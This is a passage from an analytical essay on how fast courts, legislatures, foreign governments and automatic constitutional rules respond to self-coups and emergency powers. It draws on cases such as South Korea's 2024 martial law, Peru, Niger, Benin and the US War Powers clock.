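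Open refusal to obey a court is still rare. President Truman gave back the steel mills he had seized in 1952, and President Nixon handed over the tapes that led to his resignation. The second Trump administration's record is more mixed. In July 2025, The Washington Post found that opponents or judges had accused the administration of defying or frustrating the courts in 57 of the 165 lawsuits it had lost. Baude and colleagues think the accusations are broadly right, though some depend on how an order is read.

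One of those disputes concerned Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported to El Salvador. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2025 that the government had to "facilitate" his release. Senior officials repeatedly insisted that he would never return, but in June the government brought him back to face criminal charges. By pledging to follow the Supreme Court's decisions, the administration has given up the claim that it can lawfully defy them, though it can still delay.

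Judges can also choose remedies that depend less on the executive. The British justices declared that Parliament was still in session, and the Speaker and members resumed sitting without the court having to order Johnson to do anything. A ruling that a decree is void can give a bank grounds to refuse a transfer, or a land registrar grounds to refuse a deed, without waiting for the president to obey. Such a ruling works best when it reaches these people before they have acted, and when the executive can't dismiss them. A declaration could not have freed Daniel Madzimbamuto, because the government that ignored it also ran the prison.

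## How fast legislatures respond

Unlike a court, a legislature doesn't have to wait for someone to sue, and in some countries its vote alone can end a state of emergency. Legislators in Peru and South Korea have voted against a self-coup within three hours, but laws to restrain a president can take months or never pass.

### What a vote requires

Legislators need the power to meet. If only the executive can convene them, or if it can lawfully send them home, as in a British prorogation, a majority may have no way to begin a response.

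A legislature can respond only if enough members attend. South Korea's constitution lets the National Assembly demand an end to martial law by a majority of all its members, which means 151 of 300. An absence has the same effect as a vote against, so a president can defeat the motion by keeping enough members out of the Assembly.

Some members who attend may belong to the president's party. They may owe their seats to the president, and voting against their leader could end their careers if the president stays in power.

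Finally, officials have to obey the vote. On March 30, 2022, eight months after President Saied closed Tunisia's parliament, 116 of its 217 members got around the soldiers by meeting by video and voted to cancel his emergency measures. The government did not act on the vote. Saied dissolved parliament that day, and the authorities began investigating members who had taken part.

### South Korea, December 3 and 4, 2024

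President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a late-night television address, accusing the opposition parties that controlled the National Assembly of anti-state activities. Some opposition politicians had warned since September that he was planning this, but his office had called the warnings groundless. The Assembly was already in its regular session, so the speaker only had to call a sitting.

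Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* and Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos* give some of the times below. Accounts differ by a few minutes, but they differ more on when the sitting opened.

| Time | At the Assembly | Yoon and the security forces |
|---|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | | Yoon declares martial law |
| 10:40 p.m. | The main opposition party calls for an emergency sitting | |
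| 10:48 p.m. | | Troops ask to fly helicopters through restricted airspace, and the command in charge refuses |
| 11:00 p.m. | Members begin climbing the fences | A decree banning all Assembly activity takes effect, and police block the entrances |
| 11:31 p.m. | | The command allows the flights |
| 11:50 p.m. | Members and aides build barricades from furniture | Helicopters approach |
| 12:36 a.m. | | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
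| 12:48 a.m. | The speaker opens the sitting | At about this time, Yoon orders commanders to drag members out |
| 1:02 a.m. | Members vote 190 to 0 to end martial law | |
| 1:11 a.m. | | Soldiers begin to withdraw |
| 4:30 a.m. | | The cabinet lifts martial law |

The vote came 155 minutes after the declaration, but martial law remained formally in force for another 208 minutes, so enforcement took up more than half of the reaction lag. Members stayed in the chamber until nearly 6 a.m., by which time the cabinet had confirmed the end of martial law.

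Yoon's side was also delayed. The command that controlled the airspace refused to let the helicopters in for 43 minutes because nobody would explain what the flights were for. Soldiers entered the building only 26 minutes before the vote. Without that refusal, they might have arrived before there were enough members to hold it.

### Why the vote succeeded

South Korea's constitution let the Assembly lift martial law by a simple majority vote in its single chamber, and the president had no veto. But the Assembly already had this power in May 1980, when General Chun Doo-hwan's soldiers kept members from meeting to discuss lifting martial law. Asia Times counts Chun's takeover as a successful self-coup.

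Another constitutional check failed before the declaration. The cabinet is supposed to deliberate on martial law, but Yoon summoned only some of its members, and several testified that he simply told them his decision. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence partly for this, as Kim Tong-hyung (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. The ministers' responsibility is less clear. The same court overturned the conviction of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, in November and sent his case back for lack of proof, according to ABC News' *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-PM* (2026).

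The opposition supplied 172 of the 190 votes, and those 172 alone were 21 more than the motion needed. Eighteen members of Yoon's party joined them, and about 90 were absent. The party's floor leader, Choo Kyung-ho, had changed the location of an emergency party meeting three times, which prosecutors called a deliberate attempt to keep members from voting. A court acquitted him in November 2026. Yoon Min-sik (2026) reports in *Court clears Choo Kyung-ho of playing role in Yoon's martial law* that the judges found too little evidence that the president had asked Choo to obstruct the vote or that Choo had agreed.

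Citizens gathered outside and helped some members over the fences, while staff inside barricaded the chamber and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, the judges credited the quick vote to "citizens' resistance and the passive performance of duties by military and police forces", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*.

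About 300 soldiers had entered the building, probably enough to empty the chamber if they had been determined to. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun, testified that Yoon phoned him and told him to break down the door and drag members out. Kwak ordered his troops not to enter the chamber, and had already forbidden them to issue live ammunition to individual soldiers. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) gives much of the credit to lower-ranking soldiers who disobeyed.

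The trial court that sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026 saw the night differently. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges held his decisive act to be sending troops to stop the Assembly from working. But they counted efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force as a reason for leniency and did not consider the plan highly sophisticated, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Both sides have appealed. If some of the restraint came from the planners, the night is weaker evidence that soldiers would resist a more ruthless leader.

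The soldiers' reluctance was probably necessary, whatever its source. The crowd's contribution is harder to judge, since soldiers may hesitate because people are watching and filming them. Asia Times notes that mass protest can make soldiers nervous enough to defect. The vote then gave them a lawful reason to leave, and they began withdrawing within ten minutes.

### Peru in 1992 and 2022

On the night of Sunday, April 5, 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress. Soldiers surrounded the Congress building and confined leading legislators to their homes, and the military commanders publicly backed Fujimori. Members of Congress met elsewhere, declared the presidency vacant and on April 21 swore in the first vice president, Máximo San Román. The army ignored San Román, and Fujimori stayed in power until 2000.

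Pedro Castillo tried something similar on December 7, 2022. Shortly before noon, he announced that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. The constitution allows a president to dissolve Congress only after it has rejected two cabinets, which it had not done. Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police refused to support him. About two hours after his speech, Congress removed him with the votes of 101 of its 130 members. Police arrested him as he tried to reach the Mexican embassy, and Congress swore in his vice president that afternoon.

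Congress was unusually well prepared because members had already gathered to vote that day on a motion to remove Castillo for other reasons. The motion needed 87 votes. A similar one had won only 55 in March, but Castillo's attempt to close Congress gave his opponents the votes they had lacked.

Peru's Congress declared the presidency vacant both after Fujimori dissolved it in 1992 and after Castillo tried to in 2022. It took longer in 1992, but even a declaration on Fujimori's first night would have faced the same soldiers enforcing the dissolution. Castillo had no force to carry out the dissolution he announced.

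Fujimori also had far more public support than Castillo. He closed Congress during a guerrilla war and an economic collapse, and polls found that more than 70 percent of respondents approved. But the Congress that removed Castillo was even less popular than he was, so its success did not depend on popularity.

### Guatemala in 1993

On May 25, 1993, President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala suspended the constitution, dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court, and imposed censorship. He also tried to dissolve the Constitutional Court, but its judges ruled his actions illegal the same day. The electoral tribunal refused to organize the election he wanted, and business leaders, unions and community groups joined in demanding a return to constitutional rule.

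The army at first went along with Serrano, but it abandoned him on June 1, after the Constitutional Court called on the defense and interior ministries to enforce its ruling. He fled the country. The vice president, Gustavo Espina, tried to take over, but the court ruled him ineligible. On June 5, Congress chose the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, as president over a candidate backed by the army.

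Congress did little to remove Serrano, because it could act freely only after others had forced him out. The court's ruling gave the officers and civilians who later turned against him a common legal position, though it did not stop him on the first day.

The legislature Guatemalans were defending was also unpopular. In January 1994, voters approved reforms that cut its term short, and only 21 percent turned out to elect the next one.

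| Self-coup | The legislature | The army | Public opinion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992 | Soldiers kept it from its building | Backed the president | Mostly approved | The president kept power |
| Guatemala, 1993 | Chose a successor after the president fell | Backed him, then changed sides | Organized opposition grew | He fell in a week |
| Peru, 2022 | Voted in about two hours | Refused to back the president | Divided, with Congress very unpopular | He fell the same day |
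| South Korea, 2024 | Voted in 155 minutes | Deployed but held back | Mostly opposed | Martial law ended in six hours |

In each case, the president succeeded only if the army stayed loyal. That loyalty depends partly on what legislators and the public do, because officers use their actions to judge which side will win. A fast vote therefore matters most while officers are still choosing sides. Peru's Congress quickly gave them a lawful successor to obey in 2022, but in 1992 the commanders had already chosen Fujimori by the time Congress offered one.

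### Ordinary legislation and the veto

Legislators can use an emergency motion to vote on a single question about an existing decree. An ordinary law takes longer because they also have to agree on its wording, and many countries have hurdles like those that slow the US Congress.

As passed in 1976, the US National Emergencies Act let majorities in both chambers of Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't make binding decisions that way, so in 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a resolution that the president can veto. Ending an emergency over the president's objection now takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

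President Trump declared his border-wall emergency on February 15, 2019. By March 14, both chambers had voted to end it. Under the original Act, those votes would have ended the emergency after 27 days. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds.

### Slow by nature or unwilling to act

Legislatures can act quickly when a majority is eager to. In September 2019, British legislators who opposed leaving the European Union without a deal seized control of the parliamentary timetable on a Tuesday. Their bill became law the following Monday, against the government's wishes and hours before prorogation began. A fast legislature doesn't necessarily restrain the executive, however. El Salvador's new Assembly removed the constitutional judges on its first day in 2021.

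Legislatures can also do nothing when they have plenty of time. The National Emergencies Act requires both chambers of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. Before 2019, neither chamber had ever voted on ending one, though no veto or locked building had prevented a vote.

To respond, a legislature needs enough willing members to meet the threshold in its rules, which may be higher than a majority. In the border-wall case, majorities in both chambers wanted to act, but that wasn't enough. In South Korea's Assembly, the same members voted under two different thresholds. Ending martial law took 151 votes, and the opposition had 192 seats. Impeaching Yoon took 200, so the opposition needed at least eight members of his party. Its first attempt, on December 7, failed because most of his party boycotted the vote. The second passed on December 14 with 204 votes.

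The opposition had the votes to end martial law within hours, but it took 11 days to suspend the president who had declared it. The higher vote threshold for suspension may not explain the whole delay, because ruling-party members may also have found it easier to reject the decree than to remove their own leader.

Procedure still sets a minimum time. Legislators can reject a decree in one sentence, but they can't write a budget or rebuild an agency in one. The fastest votes also followed blatant acts, and a leader who uses salami tactics is much less likely than Castillo was to give opponents a majority.

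Requiring fewer votes could therefore speed up a response more than shortening debates would, but it also makes the power easier to misuse. In South Korea, a simple majority can impeach most senior officials, who are then suspended until the Constitutional Court decides. The Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions between Yoon's inauguration and his declaration of martial law. The judges who removed him noted concerns that the Assembly was using impeachment to put political pressure on the government, but held that this did not justify sending in troops.

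## How fast foreign governments and alliances respond

Many foreign governments condemn a seizure of power within hours. They take longer over measures that require sacrifices of their own, such as cutting off trade or sending troops, so their reaction lag depends on which response one counts. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) proposes timing how long an organization takes to recognize a crisis, decide on measures and carry them out. It also proposes recording how precise and binding the measures are, because speed alone would rank a vague statement on the first day above an embargo on the fourth.

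### Statements and suspensions

A foreign government or alliance can issue a statement on the first day of a coup attempt, because only a few officials need to agree on the wording. The statement can warn undecided officers that other governments won't deal with the plotters, though it commits the issuer to very little. Formally declaring a coup is riskier. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that doing so too early can turn an unstable attempt into a fait accompli, presumably because the declaration treats the ousted leader as already gone.

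Suspending a country from an international organization usually takes days. *When States Misbehave* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) lists suspensions by five regional organizations between 1991 and 2014, including eight by the African Union (AU) after coups. Seven of those eight came within six days of the coup. The date listed for the eighth, Egypt in 2013, is before the coup, which must be a mistake because the AU suspended Egypt two days after it.

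The AU has continued to respond that quickly. It suspended Madagascar in October 2025, the day after the army took power (DW, *Can African Union prevent military coups like in Madagascar*, 2025). That November, it suspended Guinea-Bissau within three days of the coup there (Pan-African News Wire, 2025).

Suspension is quick partly because it does little harm to other countries. The new rulers lose their seat at meetings, but their neighbors keep trading with them. Even so, the AU sometimes declines to suspend a country. When Chad's army installed the late president's son in April 2021, the AU excused the takeover because Chad was an important partner against terrorism, according to Dersso and Shewadeg (2025), in *Coup d’état continues to surge as the African Union and regional bodies*.

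### Sanctions

Research on sanctions mostly covers whom governments target and whether sanctions work, so the best evidence on timing comes from individual cases. In the cases below, the first sanctions came four to 18 days after the seizure, but they can take much longer. The EU condemned Mali's coup of August 2020 but imposed sanctions only after a second coup in May 2021, according to the European Democracy Hub's *Crafting an EU Strategy for Coups*.

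Regional organizations tend to act before the United Nations does. TRT World Research Centre's *Unravelling African Dynamics* (2023) cites data on 43 episodes of UN sanctions in Africa, and in 29 of them a regional organization already had sanctions in place. But the African Union's rules give coup leaders, who mainly need to survive the first week, six months to restore constitutional order before it applies travel bans and asset freezes.

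Governments also choose which states to sanction. In *Are All Dictators Equal*, von Soest and Wahman (2013) studied sanctions that the United States and the EU imposed on authoritarian states between 1990 and 2010 to promote democracy or human rights. Countries were more likely to be sanctioned if they were poor, had mass protests or high inflation, or depended heavily on aid from the government imposing the sanctions. A summary of the published study, GIGA's *Not All Dictators Are Equal* (2015), adds that coups attract sanctions because they get news coverage, while close economic partners of the West often escape them. Any success rate for sanctions will therefore be higher than it would be if governments also sanctioned the hard cases.

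Shannon, in *The International Community's Reaction to Coups*, reaches a different conclusion about motives. Coups against democracies draw more reaction, but coups in oil-rich countries or major trading nations don't, which suggests that principles matter more than material interests. The two findings may be compatible, because Shannon counts international signals in general, including statements, which let governments act on principle without the financial cost of sanctions.

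Foreign disapproval seems to affect how long coup leaders last. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) found that international reactions strongly influence their time in power, especially reactions from powerful states or organizations. This gives foreign governments a reason to respond even when it is too late to restore the old government. But the finding may partly reflect their readiness to condemn rulers who already look weak.

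### Recognition

Recognition is the decision to treat someone as a country's lawful government. Most governments prefer to wait until they can see who has won. During Libya's civil war in 2011, France recognized the rebel council in March, but most states held back until late August. Thirty recognized it in the 11 days when the rebels were taking the capital, according to Landau-Wells's *High Stakes and Low Bars*. By then, recognition could do little to affect the outcome.

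Governments can withhold recognition for years, but they often give in. The African Union (AU) charter on democracy bars coup leaders from standing in the elections meant to end their rule. General Brice Oligui Nguema seized power in Gabon in August 2023 and won the presidency in April 2025 with about 90 percent of the vote, and the AU readmitted Gabon anyway. Guinea's coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, took power in September 2021 and won an election in December 2025. The AU congratulated him and lifted Guinea's suspension five days after his inauguration, according to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown*. Dersso and Shewadeg argue that officers elsewhere will conclude that they can negotiate their way out of the penalty.

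### Sending a force

Heidi Hardt (2013), in *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, measured how long four regional organizations took to start 70 operations between 1991 and 2009, counting from when the UN Security Council or the host country asked for help to when the operation began on the ground. The African Union took 3.8 months on average, the Organization of American States 4.3, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe 4.5, and the EU, which had the most money, 6.2.

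Hardt attributes the differences largely to friendships among ambassadors. Those at the AU spoke to one another outside formal meetings more often than those at the EU, whose calendars were full of official sessions. Of the 50 ambassadors interviewed, 91 percent said friendships mattered significantly to their decisions. One told Hardt that it is easier to do business with someone once you have talked with them about Formula 1 and football.

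With only four organizations to compare, it is hard to rule out other explanations. According to a review in the Global Observatory, Hardt's later book doesn't control for the type of mission, and a few civilian advisers are much easier to approve than a battalion. The averages also leave out the time before anyone asked for help. They are still a useful warning about how long a collective operation normally takes. The UN also has no army and must ask its members for troops, which *Only as fast as its troop contributors* (Oksamytna, Lundgren and Coleman, 2020) identifies as a source of delay.

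### Seven responses compared

The table measures each delay from the seizure itself or, in the Gambia, from the day the president rejected his election defeat.

| Seizure | First suspension or sanctions | Foreign force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, August 2, 1990 | UN trade embargo after 4 days | Attack began after 168 days | Coalition drove Iraq out after about 7 months |
| Haiti, September 30, 1991 | OAS call for a trade embargo after 8 days | Troops landed after almost 3 years | President returned after 3 years |
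| Honduras, June 28, 2009 | OAS suspension within a week | None | President never returned to office |
| Crimea, February 27, 2014 | First asset freezes on Russian officials after 18 days | None | Russia kept the territory |
| Gambia, December 9, 2016 | None before the troops | Troops crossed the border after 41 days | President left after 43 days |
| Niger, July 26, 2023 | Regional sanctions after 4 days | None, despite a threat | Officers kept power |
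| Benin, December 7, 2025 | None before the air strikes | Same day | Coup failed the same day |

The Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened. The Soviet Union, long Iraq's main arms supplier, voted for both the condemnation and the embargo. American troops began arriving in Saudi Arabia within a week, at the king's invitation, to defend that country. Assembling an army that could retake Kuwait took months. In November the Council authorized force if Iraq had not left by January 15. Bombing began on January 17, 1991, and the ground offensive in late February lasted about 100 hours. Governments had taken only days to recognize the invasion, condemn it and agree on an embargo, so most of the lag came from enforcement.

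Russia could veto any Security Council action over Crimea, and did so on March 15, 2014. The United States and the EU announced travel bans and asset freezes on March 17, the day after a disputed referendum on joining Russia. Vladimir Putin signed the annexation treaty the next day. Wider sanctions on Russian banks and oil technology followed in July, after fighting had spread to eastern Ukraine. The sanctions may have had other effects, but Russia kept Crimea. Imposing the March measures on the first day of the takeover would probably have changed little, because losing access to a foreign bank account was a small loss for the officials involved.

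In Honduras, soldiers put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica. The OAS gave the new government three days to restore him and then suspended the country. When he tried to fly home on July 5, soldiers blocked the runway. No country formally recognized the interim government, but an election was already scheduled for November and Zelaya's term was due to end in January 2010, so the people who had removed him needed to hold out for only seven months. They held the election on time, Congress voted against reinstating him, and his term expired. The OAS readmitted Honduras in June 2011, after the authorities let him come home as a private citizen.

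In the Gambia, a fixed date helped the governments that were responding. President Yahya Jammeh lost the election of December 1, 2016, and conceded, but changed his mind on December 9. His term ran until mid-January, which gave the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) several weeks to negotiate and to gather troops in Senegal, which surrounds the Gambia except on the coast. On January 19 the winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal. The same day, the Security Council endorsed ECOWAS's efforts and ECOWAS troops crossed the border. The troops paused for a last round of talks, and Jammeh, whose army chief had already said that his soldiers would not fight, flew into exile on January 21.

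Coup leaders in Niger detained President Mohamed Bazoum on July 26, 2023. The army command sided with them the next day, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. ECOWAS met on July 30, imposed sanctions and gave the officers a week to restore Bazoum or face possible military action. The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war. Nigeria's Senate urged its president, Bola Tinubu, to find a political solution. The deadline passed on August 6. ECOWAS ordered its standby force to prepare but never sent it, and lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024.

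Tinubu acted differently in December 2025, when soldiers seized Benin's state broadcaster and announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Talon had escaped capture, and loyal forces still held the key institutions. Benin's foreign ministry sent Nigeria a diplomatic note asking for immediate air support. It also asked for ground troops, but only for missions that Benin's commanders approved, according to NDR's *Instability in West Africa*. Nigerian jets attacked the plotters at the television station and a military camp. Benin's government announced within hours that the coup had failed. African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) calls Nigeria's response the first military intervention to stop a coup under ECOWAS's 1999 protocol.

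### What makes a fast response possible

Foreign responses are slow partly because the EU needs every member's agreement to impose sanctions and a single permanent member can block action by the Security Council. A government can avoid the wait by acting first and letting the organization join later, as Nigeria did in Benin. Its jets were over the country before soldiers from Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Sierra Leone joined the operation under ECOWAS. NATO's treaty has no provision for coups, and the alliance did not act when soldiers seized power in Greece and Turkey.

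A leader who is still free can invite foreign troops in, which makes the intervention easier for the intervening government to defend in law and at home. Talon could do this, and so could Kuwait's emir, who had fled to Saudi Arabia. Bazoum appealed for help in a newspaper article while in detention, but he couldn't coordinate an operation with anyone. Western officials told the Associated Press that the officers had threatened to kill him if neighboring countries attacked.

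Nearby forces speed up a response only if their government is willing to use them. The United States had about 1,100 troops in Niger and France about 1,500, but neither used them to free the president. If anything, the American bases gave Washington a reason to stay on good terms with whoever controlled the country. The American troops also did not act as a tripwire, because Niger's officers left them alone.

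Good intelligence helps governments respond faster if leaders believe it. French intelligence support helped Benin's government during the coup attempt. In July 1990, American agencies tracked Iraqi divisions gathering near Kuwait for about two weeks, but many American officials and Arab leaders thought the buildup was a bluff, so the warning shortened the lag much less than it could have.

Fear of retaliation held governments back over Niger and even more over Crimea. Russia had nuclear weapons and supplied about a third of the EU's imported gas. Nigeria faced no comparable danger in Benin and had much to gain. Obasi's *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* mentions cooperation against jihadist groups, a new trade agreement, and Tinubu's wish to recover the standing he had lost over Niger.

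### Speed or willingness

The first measures came after four days in both Kuwait and Niger, but only the seizure in Kuwait failed. The successful responses took from a few hours in Benin to three years in Haiti, and all of them involved foreign troops who were in action or about to be. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly concludes from past cases that military threats work only when backed by action, often by ground forces.

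Haiti shows how much the speed of a foreign response can depend on willingness to act. The United States could have defeated the Haitian army at any time after the 1991 coup against President Jean-Bertrand Aristide. In October 1993 it sent a ship carrying military trainers to Port-au-Prince, but the ship turned back when an armed crowd gathered at the dock, about a week after American soldiers had died in Mogadishu. A year later, Haiti's military rulers agreed to leave while an American invasion force was on its way. Haiti's army was no weaker in 1994 than in 1993, so the difference was that the American government had become more willing to use force.

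But governments are more willing to intervene when success looks easy, so it is hard to tell whether the intervention caused the result. Jammeh had a small army, had publicly admitted losing the election, and ruled a country almost surrounded by Senegal, which opposed him. Benin's government later said that it had asked for help to prevent heavy loss of life, not because its army was incapable, according to ADF's *ECOWAS Takes Action, Sends Message to Thwart Benin Coup* (2026). If that is right, the coup might have failed without Nigeria, though more slowly and with more deaths. The statement is weak evidence, however, because a government in that position would be unlikely to admit that it had been helpless.

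The record could make quick foreign intervention look much more effective than it is if governments intervene mostly against coups that were already likely to fail. Suppose they intervene against ten shaky coups, eight of which would have failed anyway, and leave ten solid ones alone, one of which fails. If the interventions defeat one extra coup, the failure rate is 90 percent with intervention and 10 percent without it, even though intervention changed only one outcome.

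Kuwait is the best counterexample. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, and many American officials expected thousands of their own soldiers to die. The coalition attacked anyway because its members highly valued reversing the conquest, which also threatened Saudi Arabia and its oil. In the earlier model, *B* was so large that the window stayed open for seven months, even as Iraq annexed the country and fortified the border. A plotter who takes over a small state with no oil and no powerful allies can expect a much shorter window.

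A foreign force, like a legislature's vote, has the most effect while soldiers are still choosing sides, as they were in Benin on the morning of December 7. In Niger, that period lasted about a day. By the time ECOWAS met, it faced the whole army, not just the presidential guard, and a summit held two days sooner would still have been too late.

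## Safeguards that act without deliberation

A self-executing safeguard takes effect when a defined event occurs, without anyone making a new decision. Stock exchanges use such rules to halt trading when prices plunge. A constitution can use them to skip the slowest part of many responses, which is getting judges, legislators or allied governments to agree on what to do. A fixed presidential term works in a similar way. Yahya Jammeh's term as president of the Gambia expired on a known date in January 2017, so nobody had to decide when he had overstayed.

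### Four parts of an automatic rule

A self-executing safeguard needs a trigger, someone to certify that the trigger has occurred, a consequence, and someone to carry it out. Suppose a constitution automatically removes any president who cancels an election. Legislators no longer have to vote on dismissal, but the discretion moves to those who certify the cancellation and those who enforce the removal. A president who postpones an election for two months after an earthquake will deny having canceled it, and someone has to decide whether the postponement counts as a cancellation. If the electoral court makes that decision, a president planning ahead will try to choose its judges. Once the court has ruled, the palace guards still have to choose whom to obey.

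A rule leaves less discretion when its trigger is a date or a number that anyone can check. The table lists the rules roughly in order of how much human action they need, from least to most.

| Rule | Trigger | Who certifies it | Consequence | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a US president's term | Noon on January 20 | Anyone with a clock | The president loses office | Officials who obey the successor |
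| French state of emergency | 12 days without a law extending it | Anyone with a calendar | Emergency powers lapse | Police and other officials |
| Ackerman's proposal | Too few votes to renew an emergency | Whoever counts the votes | Emergency powers lapse | Police and other officials |
| French parliament's right to sit | The president takes exceptional powers | The president, by announcing it | Parliament may meet | Its members |
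| Snapback of UN sanctions | A complaint, then 30 days without a new resolution | The country that complains | Old sanctions return | Each government |
| US war clock | 60 days without authorization | In practice, the president | The fighting must stop | The president |
| US aid cutoff | The military deposes an elected leader | In practice, the State Department | Aid stops | US aid officials |
| African Union suspension | An unconstitutional change of government | A council of 15 member states | The country loses its seat | The African Union |
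| End of South Korean martial law | A vote by a majority of all legislators | The speaker | The president must lift it | The president and cabinet |

A safeguard that needs less human action isn't necessarily more effective. South Korea's president must lift martial law if 151 legislators vote to end it, and such a vote ended martial law within hours in 2024. The US War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities applies without a vote, yet presidents have repeatedly kept fighting past the deadline.

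### Terms and emergencies that run out

The US Constitution ends a president's term "at noon on the 20th day of January". Donald Trump was still disputing his defeat that morning in 2021, but at noon officials began taking orders from Joe Biden without anyone having to remove Trump. The constitutional deadline determined only when Trump's term ended. Congress first had to count the electoral votes to establish who came next, so efforts to keep Trump in office focused on the count, which his supporters interrupted by attacking the Capitol.

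A term is harder to end when there is no successor. Joseph Kabila's last permitted term as president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo expired in December 2016, but the constitution let him stay until an elected successor took over. The authorities delayed the election for two years, and he stayed in office until January 2019. In the Gambia, legislators tried to extend President Yahya Jammeh's term by 90 days just before it ran out.

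Most leaders who reach a term limit leave on time, according to Little and Meng's count. Some may have wanted to retire anyway, so the limit can't be credited with every departure.

The Roman Republic limited its emergency ruler, the dictator, to six months in office. The Senate could ask the two consuls, the annual chief executives, to appoint a dictator, but a consul couldn't appoint himself. About 90 men held the office over three centuries without overstaying. Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the title without the time limit.

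Emergency powers can also lapse unless someone renews them, but the strength of this safeguard depends on who can do so. An American national emergency "shall terminate on the anniversary of the declaration" unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The president therefore decides whether to keep his own emergency powers, and presidents have continued to renew the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

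In France, extending a state of emergency beyond 12 days requires an act of parliament. Parliament passed six extensions after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and the emergency ended when the last one expired in 2017. Shortly before then, parliament made several of the emergency measures permanent law, including restrictions on movement without a warrant and the closure of religious establishments, according to Temple University's *Permanent Emergency*.

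In 2004, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers after terrorist attacks progressively harder to renew. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would require 60 percent of the votes, the one after that 70 percent, and all later ones 80 percent. In a chamber of 100 members, 41 opponents could end the emergency at the second vote, and 21 could at the fourth.

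Ackerman expected presidents to use the powers more gently if they would soon need opposition votes. Cautious legislators could support the first extensions to prove they were tough on terrorism, then change sides. Since a president could also win votes by hiding abuses, Ackerman would give opposition members most of the seats on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. A president couldn't escape the 80 percent requirement by letting an emergency lapse and declaring another the next day, because the threshold would fall only in steps, every two months.

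South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires 60 percent of the National Assembly to approve every extension after the first. Neither version would restrain a leader whose party dominates the legislature. El Salvador's constitution limits a suspension of rights to 30 days at a time, but legislators have renewed the one that began in March 2022 more than 40 times. President Bukele's supporters hold far more seats than even Ackerman's highest threshold would require.

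Ackerman acknowledged that once elaborate emergency powers existed, officials might start using them for moderate crises. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) were more hostile, scorning the fashion for setting the Constitution aside in emergencies.

### Protecting a legislature's chance to respond

Article 16 of the French constitution lets a president take sweeping powers when the state is in grave danger. While the president holds them, parliament "meets as of right", and the president can't dissolve the National Assembly. Only Charles de Gaulle has used Article 16, after generals in Algeria rebelled in April 1961. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers for five months.

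Parliament did sit during those months, but its guaranteed right to meet didn't ensure that it could act. When members met in September, de Gaulle maintained that they couldn't legislate outside their normal session, and the Assembly's president refused to accept a motion to dismiss the government. Since 2008, the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws, has also had to examine any use of Article 16 that lasts 60 days, without waiting for a request.

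Tunisia's parliament had a similar right to stay in session in 2021, but soldiers locked it out. South Korea's constitution goes further and says that when a majority of all legislators asks for an end to martial law, "the President shall comply". President Yoon therefore had no legal ground to refuse in December 2024.

### The 60-day war clock

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a US president who sends forces into hostilities without authorization must report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress has approved the operation, the president "shall terminate any use of United States Armed Forces" 60 days after the report is due (quoted in Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sen. Schiff on Trump Administration’s New Letter Claiming Iran War is ‘Terminated’*, 2026). Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* explains that this backstop is valuable because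 Congress otherwise needs two-thirds of each chamber to order a withdrawal over a veto.

Congress never defined "hostilities" in the statute. The House committee that drafted the statute wanted the word to cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but armed conflict was a clear danger. In 1975, the State Department told Congress that the word meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with an enemy. Later administrations have preferred the narrower meaning.

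In 2011, the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline. It argued that the bombing did not amount to hostilities because the mission was limited, no American ground troops were at risk, and escalation was unlikely. In November 2025, the Trump administration made a similar argument about its strikes on alleged drug boats, mostly carried out by drones beyond the boats' reach. It had reported the first strike to Congress in September, though it needed to do so only if it considered the strike hostilities.

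Another way to avoid the deadline is to report one conflict as a series of separate incidents, each of which restarts the clock. The Reagan administration did this in 1987 and 1988 with its clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf, which were part of one conflict that lasted at least ten months. Just Security calls this salami slicing.

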